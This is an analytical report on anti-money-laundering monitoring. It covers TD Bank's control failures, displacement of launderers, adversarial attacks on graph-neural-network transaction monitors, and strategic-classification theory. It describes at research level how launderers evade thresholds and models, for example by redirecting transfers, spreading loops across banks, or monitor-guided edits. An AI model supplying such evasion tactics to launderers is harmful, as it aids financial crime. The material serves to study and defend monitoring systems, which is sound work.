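|---|---|
| Domestic electronic transfers such as payroll and bills, most cheques, transfers between TD accounts | From about 2011 |
| Large cash deposits by businesses | 2011 to late 2022, after the bank switched off the rules to recalibrate them |
| Payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between people | Not at all from April 2017 to March 2020, then with badly set rules |
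| Extra checks on high-risk customers | Never introduced, although a regulator asked for them in 2015 |
| Countries added to the high-risk list | The monitored subset went without additions from 2013 |

A threshold can fail even when nobody evades it. The bank's Zelle rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so an alert was practically impossible. An employee complained that suspicious Zelle payments got lost among much larger wire transfers.

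TD knew how to look for such failures by sampling transactions below its alert thresholds, but from 2018 to 2022 it did this for only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules. After U.S. Bank's 2018 settlement over its capped alerts, TD's head of US anti-money-laundering compliance assured a committee that staff sampled below each threshold, although the bank had effectively stopped by then.

Some TD Bank employees assumed that criminals had noticed its old monitoring rules. In October 2021, a technologist asked a colleague what "the bad guys" had to say about the bank. The colleague replied "Easy target" and mentioned the old rules. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

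The public reporting threshold didn't stop TD's best-known launderer, Da Ying Sze, either. He did not split his cash into small deposits, and he sometimes brought in more than a million dollars in a day. The bank filed currency transaction reports, but 564 of them, covering $412.9 million, left out his name and listed the people who had lent him their accounts. Sometimes the account holder sat in the background while Sze dealt with the cashier.

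### Where the money goes when controls tighten

Launderers may respond to tighter controls at one bank by moving to another bank, another place or another way of handling money, which economists call displacement. The bank would then see fewer suspicious payments, just as it would if the laundering had stopped.

TD is an example of displacement between banks, because it attracted people whom other banks had shut out. Cash withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021, although TD had no branches in the country. One network made about 70% of its withdrawals in Colombia through TD. Other banks' controls can't be the only reason for the rise, because some TD employees took bribes, and TD had lax limits on debit cards and lower fees for foreign withdrawals than its competitors.

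Studies that look beyond one bank rely on indirect signs, because nobody has a record of where illicit money goes. *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, by Williams, Slutzky and Villamizar-Villegas, examines a Colombian rule meant to keep drug money out of the banks. Deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that the rule worked there. It is harder to tell where the money went instead. The rule also hurt people with no connection to drugs, because banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending in other municipalities.

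RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* reports that after Caribbean tax havens tightened their rules in 2009, businesses expanded in the countries the money had come from. The growth was concentrated in cash-heavy sectors, among establishments with few workers and high revenue per worker. A front company that books criminal cash as sales would fit that pattern, because it needs revenue but hardly any staff. Some honest businesses fit it too, so the study supports the idea that part of the money moved home but doesn't show how much.

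In *The Weight of Compliance*, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume found that tougher enforcement in the United States made small banks shrink and large banks grow in counties more exposed to laundering. They point to compliance costs, which are a heavier burden for small banks. Business therefore moved from small banks to large ones, but the finding doesn't establish that criminals' money did too.

Critics of anti-money-laundering controls often cite how little money they catch. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) report estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money and payments, replies that controls also work by forcing criminals to use more expensive ways to move money. It cites research on six cases between 2003 and 2011 in which drug traffickers paid specialist brokers to get their earnings from the Netherlands to Colombia, an expense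 they would have avoided if they could have used an ordinary bank transfer.

Displacing launderers can be a partial success. If a launderer who paid 2% to move money through a bank has to pay 10% for couriers, the crime is less profitable even if the police seize nothing. Moving from a strict bank to a lax one with lower fees does not reduce the profit, and that appears to be what happened at TD.

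### How calculating are launderers?

How much a leaked threshold matters depends on what launderers would do with it. In economic models, a launderer weighs the likelihood and severity of punishment against the cost of splitting payments, and chooses the combination that costs least overall. Such a launderer would pay to learn the threshold and make deposits just below it. The Department of Justice (2018) described criminals similarly, telling Congress that crime is a business and that criminals look for weaknesses in banks' compliance.

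Many criminologists who work from case files are sceptical. They describe launderers who stick to familiar methods, rely on relatives and acquaintances, and take opportunities as they arise. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how rational and sophisticated launderers are. This matters for their test because, if launderers don't optimise, they won't cluster just below a threshold even when they know it, and a null result can't show whether the thresholds have leaked.

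The TD case has evidence for both views. The launderers responded to costs and opportunities. Sze chose the most permissive bank and spent more than $57,000 on gift cards for its employees so that they would keep processing his transactions. The network that withdrew money in Colombia benefited from low fees and collected as many as 46 debit cards on one account.

Inside the bank, though, the same people took few precautions. Sze's conduct was obvious to cashiers, one of whom reported that a customer was depositing a lot of cash every day. The Colombian network reused the same passports across its accounts. Neither seems to have tried to stay below any of the bank's thresholds, and for years both faced few consequences for that.

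A launderer who chooses a bank carefully can be careless when using it, because the choice has already removed most of the risk. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* covers a University of Maryland study which concluded that many banks take extreme precautions while others ignore illicit deposits. As long as that is true, finding a lax bank is easier than working out a strict bank's thresholds.

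Court cases can't show how common each type of launderer is, because careful launderers, like careful deepfake fraudsters, are less likely to appear in them. Investigators may never see the launderers who optimise as economic models assume. Sze's three years at TD show that a launderer can succeed without being sophisticated. Simulated attacks on learned monitoring models have the opposite bias, because they usually assume an opponent who optimises and so measure what a very capable launderer could do.

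A change in the $10,000 threshold would offer better evidence. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). If the threshold rises, customers who deliberately keep their deposits just under $10,000 should start making larger ones within weeks, while those who do so from habit should carry on as before. Many of these customers will be honest shopkeepers, so researchers would need to look separately at accounts that banks had reported for other reasons.

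## How well do machine-learning transaction monitors hold up when launderers adapt?

Most threshold rules check one customer's payments at a time, so launderers who pass money through many accounts can keep any one account from standing out. Machine-learning models can also use the connections between accounts, but launderers can change those too, and researchers have recently begun to measure how much this lowers the models' accuracy.

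### How payments become a graph

A bank stores payments as rows in a table, each with a sender, recipient, time and amount. A program can turn these records into a graph, in which each account is a point and each transfer is an arrow from sender to recipient. If one account pays another repeatedly, several arrows join the same two points.

In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), Altman, Blanuša and colleagues describe a payment simulator they built at IBM. In their example of eight transfers among five accounts, account A sends $1,400 to account C in May, C sends 1,200 Swiss francs to D in June, and D sends $1,100 to A in July. These three transfers are scattered rows with different payment types in the table, but in the graph they form a loop that returns the money to A, which the researchers call a strong indicator of laundering.

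Simulators build laundering from a small set of such shapes, all of which have innocent counterparts:

| Shape | How the money moves | Innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Many accounts pay one | A shop's customers |
| Fan-out | One account pays many | A payroll |
| Cycle | Money passes through other accounts and returns to the first | Companies that buy from one another |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several, which all pay the same final account | A builder whose subcontractors share a supplier |
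| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one, which then pays several others | Almost any business |

Östman and colleagues include fan-ins and fan-outs among the normal and the laundering patterns in their simulator. A shape alone is therefore weak evidence of laundering, and a model has to combine it with amounts, times and other details.

### How a graph neural network scores a transfer

A graph neural network first represents each account and each transfer as a list of numbers. It then updates the accounts' numbers in rounds. In each round, it computes a message for every transfer an account has received by combining the sender's numbers with those of the transfer, such as its amount and date. A learned formula then uses these messages to update the account's numbers.

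Each round brings in information from accounts one transfer further away. In the IBM example, account C receives money from A, B and E, so after one round C's numbers reflect three payers. After a second round, D's numbers reflect C's three payers, because C pays D. Once the rounds are over, the model combines the numbers for the sender, the recipient and the transfer into a score. Training adjusts the formulas until laundering transfers tend to score higher than honest ones.

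In *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023) addressed blind spots in this basic design with three additions. Messages also travel backwards, so an account's numbers reflect the accounts it pays. Numbering the connections lets the model distinguish ten payments by one payer from single payments by ten payers. Marking an account lets the model detect a path that returns to it. The researchers proved that a model with all three additions can in theory detect any pattern of directed transfers.

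In practice the additions improved the F1 score on laundering by up to 30%. F1 combines precision and recall at one alert threshold into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model scores a transfer partly by the activity around it, so a launderer could lower one payment's score by moving another, without changing the first.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

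F1 depends on the alert threshold, so a low F1 can mean either a poor model or a good model with a badly chosen threshold. Researchers often rank all transfers by score, then lower the threshold gradually and record precision and recall at each step. Recall rises as the threshold falls, while precision usually drops. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking.

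The usual way to calculate it is to take the precision at the position of each true case and average the results. Suppose a model ranks ten transfers, and the three laundering transfers come first, third and sixth. The precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average is 0.72.

Nahimana and Gaba's best single model had a PR-AUC of 0.047 and caught fewer than 5% of laundering cases at its strict threshold. Ranking transfers at random would give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of transfers that are laundering, or 0.001 with one case in 1,000. The model's PR-AUC was about 47 times that, but still weak.

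### What an all-knowing attacker can achieve

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested how well the kind of model that Egressy and colleagues designed resists deliberate evasion. They assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely, as well as every payment and which ones are laundering. A program chose which transfers to redirect to other recipients to hurt the model most. For comparison, the researchers redirected the same number of transfers at random.

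The first test used artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The model had to identify which of 11 patterns each account belonged to, including fan-ins, scatter-gathers and cycles of two to six accounts. Its average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80% after an attacker redirected 10% of the transfers.

Random redirection did less damage than the attack to almost every pattern. The difference was largest for long cycles, where the attack cut the scores for cycles of five and six accounts from near perfect to below 60%. The scatter-gather score fell much less. The attacker could keep the total number of two- and three-account cycles almost unchanged while weakening the attack by less than one point, so a bank that watched only those totals for signs of tampering could miss it.

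Part of the 19-point drop may not reflect real errors. The paper defines the attack by comparing the model's predictions with the original labels. Redirecting one transfer can break a cycle, and if nobody updated the labels afterwards, the test counted correct "no cycle" predictions as errors.

The experiment on IBM's simulated bank data avoids this problem, because a redirected laundering transfer is still laundering. It used two data sets, one with 5.1 million transfers (0.102% of them laundering) and one with 6.9 million (0.051%). The model trained on earlier transfers and scored later ones. The attacker could redirect only laundering transfers, and only to accounts that had taken part in laundering at some point. The sender, amount and date of each transfer stayed the same.

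| Test | What the attacker could redirect | Share redirected | Fall in PR-AUC | Random redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns | Any transfer, to any account | 10% of all transfers | From 99% to 80% | Smaller for almost every pattern |
| IBM data | Laundering transfers, among criminal accounts | Up to 5% of laundering transfers | Under 5% | Small |
| IBM data | Laundering transfers, among criminal accounts | Up to 50% of laundering transfers | Up to a fifth | Much smaller |
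| IBM data, no restrictions | Any transfer, to any account | 10% of all transfers | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

The falls on the IBM data are relative, so a fall of a fifth would take a score from 0.60 to 0.48. The data set with more laundering contained 1,611 laundering transfers in the later period, so redirecting 5% means moving about 80 payments and redirecting half means moving about 800. Even an attacker with complete knowledge had to redirect a large share of all laundering transfers to lower the scores substantially, and redirecting payments without that knowledge had much less effect.

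The unrestricted attack did a lot of damage but is unrealistic, since launderers can't redirect the payments of honest strangers. Random redirection alone caused much of that damage, which suggests that the model's performance fell mainly because the network was scrambled.

When the attacker redirected half of the laundering transfers, the score of a second type of graph model fell by about 24% on the data set with less laundering but only about 3% on the other. Heijmans and colleagues attacked a single trained model per data set in the IBM experiments, so some of this difference could be due to chance variation in training.

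A fall in PR-AUC also doesn't measure how many more laundering transfers would get past a particular bank. That number depends on where the bank sets its threshold and how far above it the redirected transfers had scored.

### How much adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training means training a model on examples altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. Heijmans and colleagues repeatedly attacked the model during training and taught it the correct labels for the altered graph. They then ran a new attack against the finished model.

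On the artificial patterns, the hardened models scored about 88% under the 10% attack, compared with 80% for the undefended model, and still scored close to 99% without an attack. Hardening therefore recovered only about 8 of the 19 points that the undefended model lost under attack. Training against an attack that redirected only 0.5% of transfers gave most of this benefit.

The defence worked better on the IBM data. Even when the attacker redirected half of the laundering transfers, the score of a model trained against attacks on 20% of them fell only about as much as the undefended model's did under random redirection. Its score without an attack rose slightly. Training against a 10% attack protected the model less well on the data set with more laundering, and the losses kept growing once the attacker went beyond 10%. A bank would therefore do better to train its model against a stronger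 attack than it expects.

Defending against the unrestricted attacker lowered scores on unaltered data more, by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On two of the four data sets, the hardened model did worse than the ordinary one unless the attacker redirected more than 2% of all transfers.

In all these tests, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. Heijmans and colleagues note that a model trained to resist redirected transfers may remain vulnerable to changed amounts or dates. Similarly, retraining deepfake detectors on one generator's fakes did not reliably help them detect another's.

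### Laundering generated to escape a monitor

A real launderer can change more than the recipient of a payment. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that edits simulated laundering cases, for example by adding accounts or shifting amounts and dates. A monitoring model scores the edited cases, and the program learns which edits lower the score while keeping the payments plausible.

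To isolate the effect of the edits, the researchers changed only the laundering in IBM's simulated payments. They tested a graph network and a tree-based model, which combines many small decision trees and uses only the details of each transfer, not the network of payments around it.

| Laundering in the IBM data | PR-AUC, graph network | PR-AUC, tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
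| Edited by a language model without feedback | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited with feedback from a monitor | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| Edited with feedback from a tree-based monitor | 0.430 | Not reported |

About four-fifths of the graph network's fall from 0.638 to 0.512 occurred even when the edits were made without feedback. Much of its original score may therefore have come from the regularity of the simulated laundering, which any rearrangement would disturb. Unguided edits made the laundering easier for the tree-based model to find, so a launderer who changes patterns without feedback could become easier to detect.

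The last row is the most relevant to real attackers. Edits guided by feedback from a tree-based monitor hurt the graph network more than the other edits did, although the two kinds of model work differently. A launderer might therefore not need to know a bank's exact model. But the tree-based monitor was trained on simulated data, and a real launderer would need data comparable to a bank's own records to train a substitute.

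Ordinary AUC, used above to judge deepfake detectors, fell only from 0.986 to 0.974, while PR-AUC fell by a third. AUC can stay high because, when almost all transfers are honest, a model can rank the average laundering transfer above nearly all the honest ones and still fill the top of its list with false alerts.

The full TransXion data set has about 3 million transactions among 50,000 people and merchants. The graph network's PR-AUC was 0.288 on that data, compared with 0.638 on the IBM data and 0.992 on SAML-D, the synthetic data set that Nahimana and Gaba used. The two teams chose different inputs and dividing dates, but the gap between 0.992 and Nahimana and Gaba's 0.047 on SAML-D is very large. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks built from fixed templates overstate how robust models are, and the near-perfect score on SAML-D fits that argument.

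TransXion also gives each customer a profile with details such as income and typical payment size. Adding these profiles raised the graph network's PR-AUC from 0.288 to 0.317 and also improved the other three graph models tested. The gain is modest, but banks already collect this information in their KYC checks. A transfer that looks ordinary for a wholesaler may look odd for a student, even if the launderer has carefully arranged the network around it.

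### What happens when crime changes

Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Östman and colleagues simulated launderers who used three patterns for eight weeks and then switched to new ones. Models trained on the first eight weeks did worse as the test period moved further past the switch. Their scores recovered briefly because the new schemes began with fan-ins and fan-outs, then dropped again as later stages made up more of the activity.

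The best-known real example is *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a data set with 46,564 transactions that the analytics company Elliptic had labelled as licit or illicit. A transaction counted as illicit if its sender belonged to an illicit category, such as scams or ransomware. The data come in 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. The researchers trained models on the first 34 and tested them on the last 15. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.788, and a simple graph network had 0.628. The forest's inputs included summaries of neighbouring transactions, which gave it some of the network's advantages.

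The test period included the closure of a dark market, an online marketplace for illegal goods. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) places snapshot 43 just after it. Weber and colleagues found that every method performed poorly from then on, as Uddin (2026) recalls in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) breaks the results down by snapshot. One graph network's average precision fell from 0.483 before the closure to 0.031 after it. The random forest had an F1 score of 0.821 over the whole test period, higher than any graph network tested, but that score doesn't show that its performance also collapsed after the closure.

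Maganti attributes the collapse mainly to the falling share of illicit transactions, which left the models with the wrong threshold. That share fell from 11.1% in snapshot 42 to 1.8% in snapshot 43. By snapshot 49 it was back at 11.8%, but the graph network's F1 score was still only 0.027, compared with 0.346 in snapshot 42. The illicit transactions themselves had probably changed, so a new threshold alone would not have helped much.

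Researchers trained these classifiers years after the transactions took place, so the criminals can't have been reacting to them. The collapse in performance is good evidence that models become less accurate when crime changes, but it isn't evidence of evasion.

Newer studies suggest that the original scores were too high even before the closure. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen examined an extended version of the data that labels wallet addresses in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026). The features for each address covered its whole history, including activity after the moment of prediction. When the researchers used only information available at the time and tested on later addresses, a random forest's F1 score for illicit addresses fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer beat a simple logistic regression.

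Uddin tested whether models detect laundering from how money moves or from who sends it. On Elliptic2, a Bitcoin data set of 121,810 small networks, a table of how often each sender had sent money to suspicious networks in the training data achieved a PR-AUC of 0.954 without machine learning. The best model, with 456 inputs, reached 0.975. When Uddin removed information about senders and tested on networks funded mostly by new ones, the score was 0.186, compared with 0.032 for guessing. The pattern of transactions helped a little, but most of the original score came from recognising known senders, which a launderer could avoid by using new ones.

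The problem was much smaller in the extended Elliptic data. When Uddin tested only on transactions from unseen addresses, a model's PR-AUC fell from 0.986 to an average of 0.892 across five splits of the data. The scores ranged from 0.750 to 0.981, so a single split could have been misleading. Splitting the data by date lowered the score further, to 0.808.

A model can also keep ranking transactions well while its alert threshold goes out of date. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (Bhatt and Sharma, 2026) weighted a missed illicit transaction 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alert. It compared a threshold chosen on past Bitcoin data with the best one for each new period, which nobody could know in advance. The old threshold often produced about twice the loss, or more. In an invented example with a weight of 10, a model that misses 40 illicit transactions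 and raises 100 false alerts at the old threshold has a loss of 500, while the same model at the best threshold misses 15, raises 110 false alerts and has a loss of 260.

### Which assumptions favour whom

Heijmans and colleagues describe their results as a worst case, but only some of their assumptions favour the attacker.

| Assumption in the IBM experiment | Whom it favours | What is different in practice |
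|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the model, the payments and the labels | Attacker | Launderers can't see scores or alerts |
| The attacker can use every criminal account | Attacker | Launderers control only their own accounts and mules |
| Redirecting money costs nothing | Attacker | Mules take a cut, and the money still has to reach its destination |
| Only the recipient can change | Monitor | Launderers can also change amounts and dates, or open new accounts |
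| The monitor sees payments at every bank | Monitor | A bank sees only payments that involve its own customers |
| Every label in the training data is correct | Monitor | Banks train on suspicions that nobody has confirmed |

The second assumption may not hold for all the "criminal accounts" in the experiment. IBM's simulator also counts it as laundering when a crime boss uses illicit money to pay employees or buy supplies, so these accounts may include those employees and suppliers, who would not necessarily pass on unexpected money.

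The experiment also leaves every later payment in place when the attacker redirects an earlier one. In the loop from A to C to D, if the attacker sent A's $1,400 to another account, C would have to find another source for the 1,200 francs it pays to D. A real launderer would need a further transfer to return the money to its intended route, and the monitor would see that transfer too. Longer routes also cost more. If every intermediary kept 5%, about 86% of the money would be left after three and 77% after five.

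The assumption that most favours the monitor is probably that it sees every payment. Suppose A pays C, C pays D and D pays A. If A and C have accounts at the same bank, that bank sees the whole loop, but D's bank can't see the payment from A to C. If customers chose at random among 12 equal banks, the number in Östman and colleagues' simulation, some bank would see all three transfers in only about 24% of three-account loops. Launderers could prevent any bank from seeing the whole loop by deliberately using three banks, without knowing anything about the model. Data sharing between banks would recover some of the missing information.

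The fall of up to a fifth overstates what launderers could achieve by guessing, because the attacker in the experiment had complete knowledge. The monitor's starting score is also too high, because it had a complete view and correct labels, so a real bank could find less laundering than the experiment suggests even when nobody is trying to evade the model. How many launderers would attempt this is uncertain too, since Jensen and colleagues found no sign of customers staying just under the thresholds at Spar Nord.

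The studies by Heijmans, Chen, Östman, and Nahimana and Gaba all used simulated payments, and none tested a monitor in live use at a bank. Östman's co-authors include staff of two large Swedish banks, Handelsbanken and Swedbank, but they too published results only on synthetic data. Studies of real records have a different problem, which is that they may miss some of the laundering. Altman and colleagues describe one that searched 180 million transactions from a major Italian bank for two laundering patterns, with no guarantee that it found every instance.

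A bank could still run a version of the Delft experiment on its own records by copying its confirmed laundering cases, redirecting some of the transfers in the copies and counting how many alerts disappear. The result would cover only the kinds of laundering the bank had already caught, but it would reflect the bank's own alert threshold, partial view of transactions and imperfect labels.

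## What does it take to run a classifier against opponents who adapt?

The Delft experiment measures how a fixed model performs on altered payments. In practice, banks also change their models, and launderers respond to the changes. Researchers study this as a game in which each side picks its best move given what it expects the other to do.

### Classification as a game

Spam filtering was an early test of the idea. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns costs and rewards to both the filter and the spammer. Changing a message has a cost and getting it through earns a reward, so a rational spammer changes a message only if the reward exceeds the cost.

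One test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each change.

| What the spammer could do | Spam the ordinary filter missed | Spam the game-based filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not applicable |
| Add innocent-looking words | 481 | 93 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

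For each innocent-looking message, the game-based filter calculates which spam messages a spammer would have changed into exactly that text, and how likely those originals are. This works because a spammer who wants to save effort stops making changes as soon as the message passes, so disguised spam tends to only just pass. Jensen and colleagues looked for a similar pattern when they counted payments just under Spar Nord's thresholds. But the spam filter was given the spammer's exact methods and the effort each one took, so its results are a best case.

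Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adapting, and their strategies never settled. The filter learned to treat the words spammers added as signs of spam, so spammers stopped adding them. The next filter, trained on messages without those words, treated the words as innocent again. A bank that retrains its classifier only on its latest cases could miss old laundering methods for the same reason, so it should probably keep older cases in the training data.

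*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that a firm publishes its rule and people then decide whether to change their data in response, which researchers call gaming. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home. The number predicts success until parents learn the rule and buy an attic full of unread books. A firm that knows what each change costs can predict who will make it, and choose the rule that will be most accurate after those changes.

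Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design classifiers against opponents who adapt when the cost of adapting takes certain forms. They also proved that for costs in general, even a good approximation is computationally intractable. Six years later, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) noted that such algorithms were still not widely used.

### What it costs to catch evaders again

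Suppose a bank gives each of its 100,000 customers a score from 0 to 100, and alerts start at 60. A launderer will pay to lower a score by up to 15 points, so those from 60 to just under 75 can escape. These invented figures show the scores before anyone reacts:

| Original score | Launderers | Honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 10 | 97,000 |
| 45 to 59 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 60 to 74 | 40 | 800 |
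| 75 and over | 30 | 100 |

The bank can lower the threshold to 45. A launderer who started at 60 can't get a score below 45, so the bank catches the 40 evaders again, but it also flags every honest customer who scores from 45 to 59.

| Threshold | Who lowers their score | Launderers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nobody | 70 | 900 | 7.2% |
| 60 | Launderers | 30 | 900 | 3.2% |
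| 45 | Launderers | 70 | 2,900 | 2.4% |
| 45 | Launderers and honest customers | 70 | 900 | 7.2% |

With the lower threshold, the bank flags 50 more honest customers for each extra launderer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a launderer does and how much a review burdens the bank and the customer.

If evasion is more expensive, the bank can catch evaders while flagging fewer extra honest customers. If launderers could afford to lower their scores by only 5 points, those who would have scored from 60 to just under 65 would escape, and the bank would need to lower its threshold only to 55 to catch them. If honest customers' scores are spread evenly between 45 and 60, that would flag about 670 more of them instead of 2,000.

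The last row shows what happens if honest customers can lower their scores just as easily. The 2,000 honest customers between 45 and 59 get below the new threshold, and the result is as accurate as if nobody had reacted. But they have to lower their scores by an average of 7.5 points, though they have done nothing wrong. Honest customers also rarely know that they have a score, so the third row is closer to real transaction monitoring.

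Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost social burden, meaning the average amount that people who deserve to pass would have to spend to do so. They proved, for a broad class of costs, that an institution facing people who adapt can't be more accurate than it would be with the threshold that would be best if nobody adapted, unless it raises this burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden and often choosing a threshold between that one and the most accurate one. They also note that people need time to learn how a rule works, so an institution could tighten its threshold gradually instead of imposing the full burden at once.

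### Firms learn mainly about the cases they catch

In both games, the firm has correctly labelled examples to learn from, but a bank looking for laundering has few. Laundering has no direct victim to complain, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out, and banks "generally receive little feedback" on the reports they file.

A bank also mainly investigates customers it has flagged. In the example, the 40 launderers who slip below 60 enter its records as honest customers. When the bank retrains its model on those records, the model learns that behaviour like theirs is safe. Lenders have the same problem when they record synthetic identity fraud as bad loans.

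*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tests a monitoring system on simulated payments. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard ones. If half of the criminal payments were evasive, about 19% of the standard payments and 10% of the evasive ones would have labels, so evasive payments would make up only a third of the confirmed cases. These rates were chosen for the simulation, so the gap at a real bank could be larger or smaller.

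Real labels can be weak even when a firm has investigated the cases. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) describes an insurer whose laundering labels came from limited internal investigations, without systematic feedback from the authorities. According to public court records, none of the reported cases had led to a prosecution for money laundering. Models trained only on these labels did worst, and adding related fraud cases improved them. A firm with few confirmed laundering cases may therefore benefit from training on other crimes as well.

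Labels also come late. If a bank needs a year to settle a case and launderers change their methods every six months, its newest confirmed cases show methods that are two changes out of date.

Investigating a random sample of customers below the threshold would fill some of the gap. In the example, a launderer who pays as little as possible stops just under 60. If all other scores are spread evenly, the five points below the threshold would hold about 47 launderers and 670 honest customers, so one customer in 15 would be a launderer, compared with only one in 31 among the alerts. Real launderers can't see their scores, so they would be more spread out, but U.S. Bank did find a great deal of suspicious activity just outside its limits. Some of the sample should come from much lower scores, because a cautious launderer will aim far below the threshold.

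### Should the rules be secret?

Banks keep their alert thresholds confidential, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* used spam filters to show that an opponent can learn enough from the decisions of a hidden linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to attack it.

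Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated how quickly the benefit of hiding a classifier's rule fades. On a card fraud dataset, hiding a fixed rule worked well at first. Once people had pooled about 100 observed decisions, the rule was no more accurate than if they had known it from the start.

Launderers get such feedback when they apply for an account but not when a payment raises an alert. A rule should therefore stay secret longer in monitoring than in onboarding, unless an insider leaks it.

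Secrecy can also make a classifier worse. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) simulated how loan applicants would adapt to a lender's rule, using 20,222 applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The rule set a higher bar to allow for gaming. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule is on people who don't adapt. When they had to guess it from a few other people's results, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. It was still about 4 points lower when each applicant had seen 4,096 results.

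The loss came from qualified applicants. The lender had raised the bar, assuming they would adjust to clear it, but many adjusted the wrong things or not far enough. People with few contacts on the platform had less to learn from and were more likely to be wrongly refused.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its model, people can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The classifier's worst-case number of mistakes can then grow by a factor that depends on how long people remember. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that replaced it, that factor is about 10.

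These results apply better to lending and account opening than to transaction monitoring, because they depend on honest people trying to meet the rule. Few honest customers arrange their payments to pass a laundering check. The people who study a monitoring threshold most closely are likely to be launderers, so a bank loses less by hiding it.

### Random and partly public rules

Geary and Gouk also tested a rule that doesn't need to be secret. The firm publishes two classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose getting a payment through is worth 10 to a launderer and getting past either classifier costs 6. With one known classifier, the launderer spends 6 to gain 10. If the firm picks between two at random, spending 6 gives only an even chance of success, worth 5, and getting past both costs 12, more than the payment is worth, so the launderer is better off not trying.

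Choosing at random between two classifiers helps only when the cost of getting past them is intermediate. If getting past each classifier cost 1, the launderer would pay for both, and if it cost 20, a single classifier would be enough. On Geary and Gouk's three data sets, the random pair was up to 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single rule at intermediate costs, and had no advantage when costs were very low or very high. Adding more than two classifiers helped little.

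A bank would have trouble using a random rule. Two customers with identical records could get different results, and an auditor would have to confirm that the choice really was random. Braverman and Garg (2020) add in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that a random rule is not stable, because once people have responded to it, the firm has a reason to drop the randomness. If nothing binds the firm to keep randomizing, people may stop believing that it will.

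A firm can also publish part of its rule. In the model from *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), cautious people change their data only if the change will get them past every version of the rule the firm might be using. Suppose the bank in the example announces that alerts start somewhere between 50 and 60. A cautious launderer now has to get their score below 50, which only those who start below 65 can do. Vagueness about the threshold has the same effect as a higher cost of evasion, and Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that it can do no more.

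Leaving people unsure which features count can make a classifier more accurate. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% when the rule was fully public, 94.5% when it was hidden among two possible rules, and 99.2% when it was hidden among three. More uncertainty did not always help, because it can also stop honest people from making changes that would have benefited them. The model assumes people are cautious, and a launderer willing to gamble would be harder to deter.

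Banks already do something like this, since typologies are public and each bank's thresholds and weights are not.

### Secrecy against explainability

Supervisors increasingly want banks to explain their systems. The HKMA, for example, has asked for transparent logic in AI-assisted screening. This favours simple rules, which *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) notes are self-explanatory. But simple rules are also easy for launderers and sanctions evaders to remember and pass on.

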